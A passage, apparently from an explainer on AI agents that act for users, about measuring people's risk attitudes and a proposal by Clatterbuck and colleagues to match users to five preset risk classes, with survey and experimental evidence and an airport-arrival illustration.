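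They mostly favour the tool, partly because developers share responsibility for what their systems do and so have a moral reason not to copy a reckless user. They also argue that copying requires an accurate measurement of risk attitudes, and that the usual method, asking people to choose between hypothetical lotteries, works badly. In a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and they became more cautious as the stakes rose only when the money was real. A 2014 review by the same economists found little correlation between the risk attitudes that different tasks measure, and even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changed with the method.

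Cruder measures of people's attitudes to risk work better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of overall attitudes to risk. Reports of what people had done, such as smoking or committing traffic offences, were also informative, and these measures predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs.

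This seems to conflict with Ellis and Huang's experiment, in which an AI agent predicted people slightly better from their lottery choices than from their written instructions. But the agent was predicting more lottery choices of the same kind. Lottery choices may be a much better guide to other lottery choices than to how early someone likes to get to the airport.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose asking the 0-to-10 question and matching each user to one of five preset classes. They illustrate the classes by how early a user would arrive for an international flight.

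| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The AI can then adjust within one kind of decision, for instance by asking whether a layover was too long, without applying the lesson to investments or health. That restriction is sensible because a good deal of the variation in people's attitudes depends on the area of life. In Dohmen's data, a single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation across areas.

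The classes measure how cautious a person is, but not why they are cautious. Paula and Umar might both answer 3, and the AI would treat them alike, although they disagree about the gamble between 100 and 36. The scheme may still work tolerably for both of them in everyday decisions, but it can't provide the utilities an AI would need to correct either of them.

Letting users pick from a menu doesn't fully avoid asking them to choose between lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues model the menu on a table from the investment firm Charles Schwab, which compares how \$10,000 would have grown from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio would have reached \$389,519, with a maximum loss of 14% along the way, and an aggressive one \$892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A person who picks a row is still choosing between gambles, though more familiar ones with real track records. Clatterbuck and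 colleagues also leave open whether some users would be better off, and more satisfied, with a class that differs from their own. Testing that would require a measure of how well the AI had served them other than whether it chose as they would have.
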